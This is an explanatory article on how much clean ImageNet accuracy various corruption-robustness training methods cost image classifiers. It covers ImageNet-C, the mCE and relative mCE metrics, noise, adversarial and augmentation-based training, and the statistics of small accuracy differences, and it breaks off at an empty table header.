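# The clean-accuracy cost of making image classifiers robust to common corruptions

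## Clean accuracy, image corruptions and the exchange between them

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. They do well on sharp, well-lit photographs and much worse on the same photographs with added noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Various training methods narrow that gap, but many of them cause the classifier to make a few more mistakes on undamaged images. Researchers have measured this loss since at least 2016. It ranges from zero to more than ten percentage points depending on the method, and some methods instead improve accuracy on undamaged images.

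Clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test images for which a classifier's top prediction is correct. The clean cost of a robustness method is the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline model without the method to the same model with it. It is negative if clean accuracy rises.

### ImageNet and ResNet-50

Most of the measurements use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. In this field, the name usually refers to the subset used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this subset has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. A network learns only from the training images, so its accuracy on other images shows whether it has learned the classes or merely those particular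 pictures. Because the organisers withheld the test labels, published work generally tests on the validation images, where one percentage point of clean accuracy is 500 images.

These photographs are clean partly because people choose which ones to upload. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that people tend to upload the best of several shots, so a network trained on such pictures gets few blurred examples.

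Clean accuracy is a "top-1" figure, meaning that only the network's first guess counts. Older papers often give top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five best guesses, and which is much higher. The usual test model is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) with about 25.6 million weights. The software library PyTorch offers two trained versions of it, an older one with a clean accuracy of 76.130% and a newer one with 80.858%. This difference of 4.7 points, between models with the same architecture, is larger than many of the losses in clean accuracy reported in the literature. A fair baseline therefore needs the same architecture and test procedure as the robust model and, ideally, the same length and style of training. The 2015 paper's 22.85% error for ResNet-50, for example, is not comparable with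 the 76.1% accuracy because it comes from combining predictions over ten crops of each image.

Most robustness methods work by data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images. Cropping and mirroring are standard in ordinary training, and robustness methods add harsher changes, such as noise or the textures of paintings. The choice of augmentation greatly affects clean accuracy. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), five augmentations lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by between 0.15 and 15.13 points.

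### Corruption robustness and two things it is not

A common corruption degrades an image but is not designed to fool the classifier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe ordinary causes of these corruptions. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, motion blur when a camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals coat a lens. The correct label stays the same because the object in the picture does not change.

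They also give a definition. Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ordinary accuracy is the probability $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$. If $C$ is a set of corruptions and $c(x)$ is the image after corruption $c$, then corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right].$$

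Accuracy on corrupted images is the average of a classifier's accuracies under each corruption. A classifier that gets 60% of foggy images and 20% of noisy ones right scores 40% if the two corruptions count equally. Papers still use this definition, including *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025). The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption types, at five severities each, to the ImageNet validation images. Recent work reports accuracy on clean and corrupted images together. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) starts from a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) with 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 32.9% on ImageNet-C.

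The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, while a benchmark weights its corruption types equally. A good average score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a classifier will perform on images from a camera that mostly records fog.

Adversarial perturbations are a different matter. Here an attacker searches for a small change to the pixels that makes one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding robustness as

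$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size and $b$ is a small budget. (Read literally, the formula allows one $\delta$ for all images. In the usual attack the attacker picks a fresh one for each image, which is harder to withstand.) The expectation over corruptions has become a minimum over changes, so this is accuracy in the worst case. A perturbation can be invisible to a person and still succeed, whereas most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are plain to see.

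In a natural shift, the test images are new photographs from other sources, with different cameras, places and styles of composition, and no formula turns the old images into the new ones. ImageNet-R is a similar case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it as 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and similar renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. These renditions have no clean counterparts, so the paper used ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes as an approximate baseline. Corruptions allow an exact comparison because every corrupted image has a clean original.

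### The reports of 2016

Concern that training for robustness to corruptions lowers clean accuracy predates ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite two 2016 papers on this. In their summary, fine-tuning (further training of a trained network) on several blurs can marginally decrease performance, and fine-tuning on noisy images can cause underfitting, where the network fits even its own training task poorly. The results in the original papers are more mixed.

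Vasiljevic and colleagues took VGG-16, an older network trained on mostly sharp images, and fine-tuned it for three passes through the training set on a mix of sharp images and images with four strengths of defocus blur. Top-5 accuracy on heavily blurred images rose from 60.97% to 87.01%, while accuracy on sharp images fell slightly, from 90.88% to 90.59%. When the mix contained only sharp and moderately blurred images, accuracy on sharp images rose to 91.36%. At twice the image scale, the loss on sharp images was larger, from 90.76% to 87.86%. Accuracy on sharp images collapsed only when fine-tuning left them out entirely. A network fine-tuned only on heavy blur reached 88.43% on heavily blurred images, about 1.4 points more than with the varied mix, but only 16.10% on sharp ones.

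*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) reports underfitting in the strict sense in a network that ranked images by their similarity to a query image. The network's score (correctly ordered triplets of images minus incorrectly ordered ones) was 7,312 without noise in training, 6,300 with weak noise and 5,065 with noise twice as strong. This ranking result does not show that an ImageNet classifier would be affected in the same way.

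Their remedy was to change the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

The task loss $L_0$ depends only on the clean image $x$. The noisy copy $x'$ enters through the other term, where $D$ measures the distance between the network's two outputs and $\alpha$ sets how much that distance counts. The network therefore has to perform its original task only on clean images, while giving similar outputs for both versions. An ImageNet classifier trained this way showed no loss of clean accuracy. Its top-1 accuracy on clean images was 77.9%, against 77.8% for the ordinary model, and after severe JPEG compression it was 67.9% against 61.1%.

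### Gaussian noise on a ResNet-50

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off directly for classification in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned PyTorch's older ResNet-50 at a low learning rate, keeping half the images in every batch clean and adding Gaussian noise to the other half. This noise is an independent random number from a bell curve added to each pixel value. Of the strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is heavy noise on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%.

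Clean accuracy therefore fell by 0.2 points, or about 100 of the 50,000 validation images, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by 10.2 points. Part of that gain was easy to achieve, because the network trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 corruption types, and two others, shot noise and impulse noise, resemble it. Rusak and colleagues therefore also report average accuracy without the three noise types. It rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and this 4.8-point gain is the better estimate of how much the network improved on corruptions it had not trained on. The estimate may still be slightly high, because Rusak and colleagues also used ImageNet-C scores to choose the noise strength.

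The 0.2-point loss in clean accuracy is uncertain, since Zheng and colleagues put the statistical error of accuracy on the ImageNet validation set at 0.3 points. A variant of the noise training, which varied the strength from image to image over five weaker levels, kept the full 76.1% clean accuracy and reached 49.2% on ImageNet-C (45.2% without the noise types). In another test in the same paper, the noise-trained ResNet-50 has slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, 75.3% against 75.2%, but the paper does not explain why the baseline is lower there. The noise-trained network also had 30 to 90 more passes through the training data than the baseline. On this evidence, the recipe has close to no effect on clean accuracy, and could either lower or raise it slightly.

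Other recipes with Gaussian noise do lower clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues compared their fine-tuning with an earlier attempt by Ford and colleagues (2019) on a different network, InceptionV3. Ford's group trained from scratch with noise of random strength on every image. Clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%, and ImageNet-C accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. With half-clean batches and a pretrained network, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 77.9%, and ImageNet-C accuracy rose by more than in Ford's recipe, from 41.6% to 50.2%.

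### Adversarial training is another exchange

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial perturbations, trains a network on images that an algorithm has altered to raise the network's error. It lowers clean accuracy much more than noise training does. Rusak and colleagues tested the resistance to attacks of several networks, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Shafahi and colleagues (2019). Its clean accuracy was 60.5%, 14.7 points below the ordinary model's 75.2%, but it was more resistant to attack. When an attack could shift each pixel value by at most 0.001, it classified 58.5% of images correctly, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary model and 28.1% for the noise-trained network.

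This network withstands worst-case changes, but it was less accurate than the ordinary model on ImageNet-C, which includes corruptions such as fog and blur (29.1% against 39.2%). The table gives Rusak and colleagues' accuracy measurements for each corruption type, in per cent, averaged over the five severities and rounded.

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned on Gaussian noise | Adversarially trained |
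| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 21 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 19 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 12 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 21 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 31 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 30 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 31 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 24 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 26 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 6 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 51 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 8 |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 50 | 45 |
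| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 53 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 56 |
| All 15 types | 39 | 49 | 29 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression but severely reduced it on fog and low contrast. A larger network, an adversarially trained ResNet-152, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 35.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 45.0% for a normally trained ResNet-152, and it fell below 5% on fog. Noise training reduced accuracy only on fog, by about two points.

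Adversarial training does not always harm corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made a network's predictions on small images considerably more stable under mild noise, blur and weather effects. Rusak and colleagues list other studies that found gains on small-image datasets or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and say there is no consensus in the literature. Their own result covers a few specific models on full ImageNet.

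The two trade-offs are easy to confuse because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich remark, many papers write "robustness" when they mean adversarial robustness. Someone who reads in such a paper that robustness lowers accuracy, and is thinking of fog or sensor noise, may expect a loss of 15 points, when the noise recipe above lost at most 0.2. The opposite mistake is to adopt adversarial training as protection against bad weather, lose the 15 points, and still have a classifier that fails in fog. Protection against corruptions does not reliably extend to attacks either. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that AugMix, an augmentation method for corruption robustness, does not by itself protect against adversarial examples, and that adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness to natural variation. A proof that adversarial robustness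 must lower clean accuracy would therefore not apply to blur or snow without a separate argument.

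## How ImageNet-C measures robustness and how the clean cost is read from it

ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of every ImageNet validation image, one for each of 15 corruption types at five severities. This makes 3.75 million test images in total, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019).

The corruptions come in four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the noise caused by the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, like those caused by bit errors). The blur group has defocus, motion and zoom blur, and glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group has contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.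 Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within each severity level, such as a different fog cloud for each image.

The mildest corruptions are barely noticeable, while the harshest can leave little to recognise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of an image, omits severity 5, the harshest level, because the damage often hides the object. This omission raises the average score, so averages over four severities are not comparable with averages over all five.

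### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. A network trained on the test corruptions can get a good score without handling unfamiliar ones well. The 2018 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* therefore ruled out training on any of the benchmark's 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may still train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

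Researchers still need some corrupted images for choosing settings such as the strength of training noise, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise (stronger on brighter pixels), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. These are a weak safeguard against tuning to the benchmark. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the four look much like the 15 test corruptions, so settings that suit the four will tend to suit the test corruptions too.

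### What the extra JPEG step does

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Researchers can avoid this by running the corruption programs themselves and passing the result straight to the network, which is known as applying the corruptions "in memory".

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested their noise-trained InceptionV3 network on images with noise added in memory and on the released, compressed files. On the harshest Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the files. In their example, the network labels a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed copy "submarine" with 52%, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Compression probably causes the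 drop by discarding fine detail, which makes up most of pixel noise, so the noise in the files differs somewhat from the noise the network trained on.

This changes how useful a method appears to be. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, noise training raised InceptionV3's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the compressed files. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives both kinds of score for a ResNet-50. Training with Gaussian noise lowered its average corruption error, relative to the baseline, by 1.9% on the files and by 10.2% without the extra compression. The second score covers only 12 of the corruptions, which gives the three noise types more weight. Without those three, the reductions are 1.2% on the files and 0.9% without the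 extra compression, so nearly all of the difference comes from noise.

The version of the benchmark a paper uses affects the measured benefit but not clean accuracy, so the same loss of clean accuracy can look worthwhile in one paper and not in another. Rusak and colleagues used the released files, as the benchmark's makers advise, so skipping the compression cannot explain why their noise training helped more than Ford's. Mintun and colleagues applied all the corruptions in memory. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts the two versions of a corruption as separate tests.

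### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) compares the total over the five severities with that of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

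On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five severities. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested classifies 29% of these images correctly, so its error is about 71%. Dividing 71 by 88.6 gives a corruption error of 0.80, usually written as 80, which matches the value that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for ResNet-50. Repeating this calculation for the other 14 corruptions and averaging all 15 results gives their mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by construction, and a worse network can exceed 100.

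Dividing by AlexNet's error stops hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes a point of accuracy count for more on corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. AlexNet's error is 56.5% under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one percentage point less error lowers mCE by 0.12 on brightness and by 0.07 on impulse noise. Any other reference network would work as well as AlexNet, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note, but the mCE values would change. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, report that slightly different versions of the test are in use, and they take their AlexNet errors from another group's paper. Such differences in setup may be enough to explain small differences in mCE between papers.

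Clean images do not appear anywhere in the formula. If a method makes a network worse on clean photographs and better on corrupted ones, its mCE improves and gives no hint of the loss. Papers therefore have to report clean accuracy beside it. (Where a paper prints clean errors instead, the clean cost is the robust model's error minus the baseline's.)

### Relative mCE and how it misleads

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a score that does include clean images. It measures how far a classifier's performance drops when the images are corrupted:

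$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)} .$$

The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but its results match the formula only with them. The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to about 71%, an increase of 47.1 points. AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. The ratio of these increases is 104%, so by this score ResNet-50 is slightly less robust to noise than AlexNet, although it classifies far more noisy images correctly.

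The relative score serves a reasonable purpose, separating networks that hold up under corruption from those that merely start with a low error. But it is a bad guide to a trade-off, because it improves when clean accuracy falls and corrupted error stays the same. Suppose model A has 24% error on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones, and model B has 25% and 60%. B is worse on clean images and no better on corrupted ones, but its error rises by 35 points while A's rises by 36. AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions is 78.9%, or 35.4 points above its clean error. On a corruption where AlexNet has that average error, A's relative score is 102 and B's is a better 99, while both have an ordinary corruption error of 76.

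The effect is somewhat larger over all 15 corruptions, because AlexNet loses little accuracy on brightness and JPEG compression, which makes the denominators for those two small. Based on the published AlexNet errors, a network's relative mCE improves by about 3.3 for each point of clean accuracy it loses, if its corrupted accuracy stays the same. In the extreme case, a program that gives the same answer for every image has a perfect relative mCE of 0, though its ordinary mCE would be about 129.

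### The first results for architectures

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied both scores to existing networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
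| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed. The table shows no loss of accuracy on corrupted images as clean accuracy improved.

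A network with higher clean error can still have a lower mCE. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). MSDNet and Multigrid, which process an image at several scales at once, show the same pattern. Both have 24.6% clean error, and their mCEs are 73.6 and 73.3. DenseNet-121's lead over ResNet-50 is larger in relative mCE, at 12.2 points, but about 5.5 of those points come from its extra 1.7 points of clean error.

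Those 1.7 points are not a clean cost, because DenseNet-121 is a different architecture rather than a ResNet-50 with a robustness method added. ResNeXt-50, a modified ResNet, beats ResNet-50 on both clean accuracy and mCE, so its lower mCE did not require a loss of clean accuracy.

### How precisely a small cost can be known

Many reported clean costs are a few tenths of a point, so random error matters. If the test images are a random sample from a larger population of photographs, the standard error of a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.76$ and $n = 50{,}000$, this is 0.19 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 0.37 points either way. If two models were tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.27 points, and a measured cost of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

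In practice both models classify the same photographs, which helps. Some pictures are hard for both and some are easy for both, and these cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Only the images on which exactly one model is right affect the result. Let $b$ be the share of images that only the baseline gets right and $r$ the share that only the robust model gets right. Then

$$\text{clean cost} = b - r, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{b + r - (b-r)^2}{n}} .$$

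Suppose that $b$ is 5.1% and $r$ is 4.9%. The baseline alone is right on 2,550 images and the robust model alone on 2,450, so the clean cost is 100 images, or 0.2 points. The standard error is 0.14 points, about half the unpaired figure. The 95% interval still runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 points, so the method may not have lowered clean accuracy at all. For a loss of 0.2 points to reach two standard errors, the models would have to differ on no more than about 5% of the images. This calculation needs both models' predictions for every image, because we can't work out how often the models differ from their published accuracies alone.

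The gain on corrupted images is much easier to establish. ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images are 75 corrupted versions of each of 50,000 photographs, so they are not independent tests. But even if a classifier got either all 75 versions of a photograph right or all 75 wrong, the standard error of a corruption accuracy of 39% would be only 0.22 points, far smaller than a 10-point gain.

The test-set error describes how the same two trained networks would do on other photographs, so it leaves out variation between training runs. A second run with the same recipe would give a slightly different network, because the initial weights and the order of the images depend on a random seed. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) trained one ResNet-50 recipe with 100 different seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. The difference between two single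 runs of the same recipe would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Estimating how much clean accuracy a method loses on average requires several runs of both recipes. Averaging five runs of each reduces the seed error of the difference to about 0.06 points, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

The figure of 0.1 comes from one training recipe. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) cites a good entry in a training competition on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The entry's accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 94.5% across runs. Corruption scores can vary more than clean ones. Mintun and colleagues ran each method five times with a ResNet-50 and found that the standard deviation of its average error on ImageNet-C was between 0.1 and 0.7 points, depending on the method.

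A few runs also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares two variants of a classifier on ImageNet-R, with three runs of each, paired by seed. The average difference was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. According to the paper, such intervals do not establish equal performance. Similarly, a clean cost that is "not significant" after three runs could still be half a point.

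### What a fair comparison holds fixed

More runs and more test images reduce random error, but they don't remove the error caused by a mismatched baseline. The baseline has to match the robust model in several ways.

Methods need to be compared on the same architecture, so Rusak and colleagues tested all their ImageNet methods on ResNet-50. They remark that a network's clean accuracy strongly influences its score on ImageNet-C and could be seen as an upper bound on it.

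Training length matters because extra training can itself raise clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for five more passes through the data, using images whose local contrast they had evened out. Clean error fell from 23.87% to 23.55%. Their baseline was the network before those five passes, so the longer training may explain part of the improvement. Comparing methods at equal training length can still disadvantage those that need longer to help. Lopes and colleagues trained for 90 passes with DropBlock, which blanks out regions inside the network, and saw no gain in clean accuracy, but earlier work had reported a gain after 270 passes.

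The robust model and its baseline should also share the rest of the training recipe. In experiments by Lopes and colleagues, label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain answers, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.7% and made its mCE slightly worse. If only the robust model had used it, the measured clean cost would have been 0.3 points too low. Other augmentations can even turn a clean cost into a gain. In the same group's experiments, adding patches of noise to the training images lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points with plain cropping and mirroring, but raised it by 0.3 when both models trained for twice as long with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image alterations. The patch settings also differed between the two experiments, so AutoAugment may not be the whole explanation.

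Most methods have an adjustable strength, so researchers need a rule for choosing it. Lopes and colleagues set a minimum clean accuracy in advance and took the most robust model above it, judging robustness by Gaussian noise to avoid tuning on ImageNet-C. The clean cost reported under this rule depends partly on the minimum chosen. Fischer and Alemi, whose method limits how much information about the image the network passes on, trained each architecture at ten strengths and highlighted the one with the best clean accuracy on the test images. This slightly favours their method over a baseline trained only once. If all ten strengths were equally good and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of the ten would still be expected to score about 0.15 points above their average. Reporting clean and corrupted accuracy at every strength avoids the problem,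 because readers can then see the whole trade-off.

Overlap between training alterations and test corruptions inflates the measured gain in robustness, which makes any loss of clean accuracy look more worthwhile. The usual precaution is to remove the shared operations. Lopes and colleagues took contrast changes out of AutoAugment but acknowledged that the remaining operations might still resemble some corruptions. Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets when the network had trained on one of the test corruptions. They also noticed that AugMix's Posterize operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images much like those with JPEG damage. Fischer and Alemi found out only after training their CIFAR-10 models that AutoAugment's settings for that dataset include brightness and contrast changes, and they warned readers against comparing those results with other papers.

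Mintun and colleagues showed that removing identical operations is not enough. They described each alteration by the average shift it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. For each of 512 training schemes built from nine basic operations, they drew 100,000 random alterations and measured the distance from each test corruption to the nearest alteration. They then trained a network with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes with a smaller distance tended to have a lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). For instance, training on superimposed shifted copies of an image, which look like motion blur, helped with motion blur even though the training set contained no blur. When they restricted AugMix to the alterations least like the test corruptions, accuracy on corrupted images fell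 by about 5 points.

These experiments used small images, and the 2018 version of the benchmark paper warns that corruption results on 32-by-32-pixel images do not predict results on larger ones. But the similarity problem is harder to dismiss, because Mintun and colleagues also found that augmentation methods helped a ResNet-50 less on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those of ImageNet-C.

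## How much clean accuracy the main training methods lose

The best-known augmentation methods change a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by anywhere from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.5. Most figures in the table below come from a comparison in *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the augmentation method of that name. The row for stylized images comes from Rusak and colleagues. The years are those of the conferences where the work appeared.

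| Training method | Year | What happens to the training images | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2016 | Cropping and mirroring | 76.1 | 38.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized plus ordinary images | 2019 | Copies in the style of random paintings join the originals | 74.6 | 45.2 | – |
| AugMix | 2020 | Each image blends with randomly altered copies of itself | 77.5 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
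| DeepAugment | 2021 | Images pass through image-to-image networks with randomly distorted weights | 76.7 | 52.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 2021 | Both methods together | 75.8 | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| PRIME | 2022 | Random filters, warps and colour changes, blended with the original | 77.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment + PRIME | 2022 | Both methods together | 75.5 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

AugMix, DeepAugment and PRIME each raised clean accuracy when used alone, and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10 to 17 points. The two combinations were even more accurate on corrupted images, but fell 0.3 and 0.6 points below the ordinary model on clean ones. The loss looks larger when compared with PRIME alone, because adding DeepAugment to PRIME lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises ImageNet-C accuracy by 4.9.

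The models in the table were trained under different conditions. Modas and colleagues used ready-made models for ordinary training, AugMix and DeepAugment, and trained their own PRIME model for 100 passes through the data. The AugMix model was trained with an extra loss term that rewards similar predictions for differently altered copies of an image. Modas and colleagues left this term out when training PRIME to save computing time. Such details could account for differences of a few tenths of a point between rows. The baseline also varies between papers. Rusak and colleagues measured 39.2% on ImageNet-C for the ordinary ResNet-50, against 38.1% here, although both papers report 48.3% for AugMix. The 6.0-point gain for stylized training is therefore measured from Rusak and colleagues' baseline.

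### How PRIME and stylized training alter images

PRIME alters images in three basic ways. A random filter mixes each pixel with its neighbours, a random warp shifts parts of the image smoothly, and a random colour curve remaps the colour values. Each has one setting for strength and one for smoothness. Within those limits, Modas and colleagues chose the maximum-entropy probability distribution, which favours particular alterations as little as possible.

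For each training image $x$, the program makes $n$ copies and applies a short random sequence of these alterations to each. It then blends the results:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \lambda_i \tilde{x}_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_0 = x,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are random, non-negative and add up to 1. Because the original image is one of the ingredients, the blend tends to stay close to it.

Modas and colleagues set the strengths of PRIME's transformations by eye, as high as they could while keeping the object recognisable. They left out added noise because most corruption benchmarks disallow it in training. But random filters can still blur an image, so some of PRIME's gain on the blur corruptions may come from the similarity between training transformations and test corruptions that Mintun and colleagues measured.

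The methods also differ in how much computation they need. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PRIME lengthened training by 27% and AugMix by 20%. DeepAugment needs two large trained image-to-image networks to produce its altered images before training starts.

Stylized training comes from Geirhos and colleagues (2019), who argued that ordinary classifiers rely too much on texture. Repainting a photograph in the style of a painting replaces its textures but keeps its shapes, so the network has to rely more on shape. The stylized model in the table was trained on both stylized and ordinary images. AugMix is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, so the stylized model's 1.5-point loss in clean accuracy is hard to justify on these figures.

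Rusak and colleagues also added stylized images to their own method, adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to produce the noise that most disrupts the classifier. Without stylized images, one version of this method kept the full 76.1% clean accuracy and reached 50.4% on ImageNet-C. Adding them lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, to 74.1%, and raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 2.2 points, to 52.6%. In another version, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points and ImageNet-C accuracy rose by 1.1. The stylized images may not be the only cause of these changes, because adding them also cut the share of clean images in each batch from 50% to 25%.

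### A study in which every augmentation lost clean accuracy

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports that five augmentations, including AugMix and DeepAugment, lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, which conflicts with the table above.

The other three were RandAugment, PixMix and style augmentation. RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard operations, such as rotations and colour changes. PixMix mixes fractals and similar patterned pictures into the training images. Style augmentation uses a network to give each image a random style, much as stylized training does. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images.

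| Augmentation | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet, clean | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
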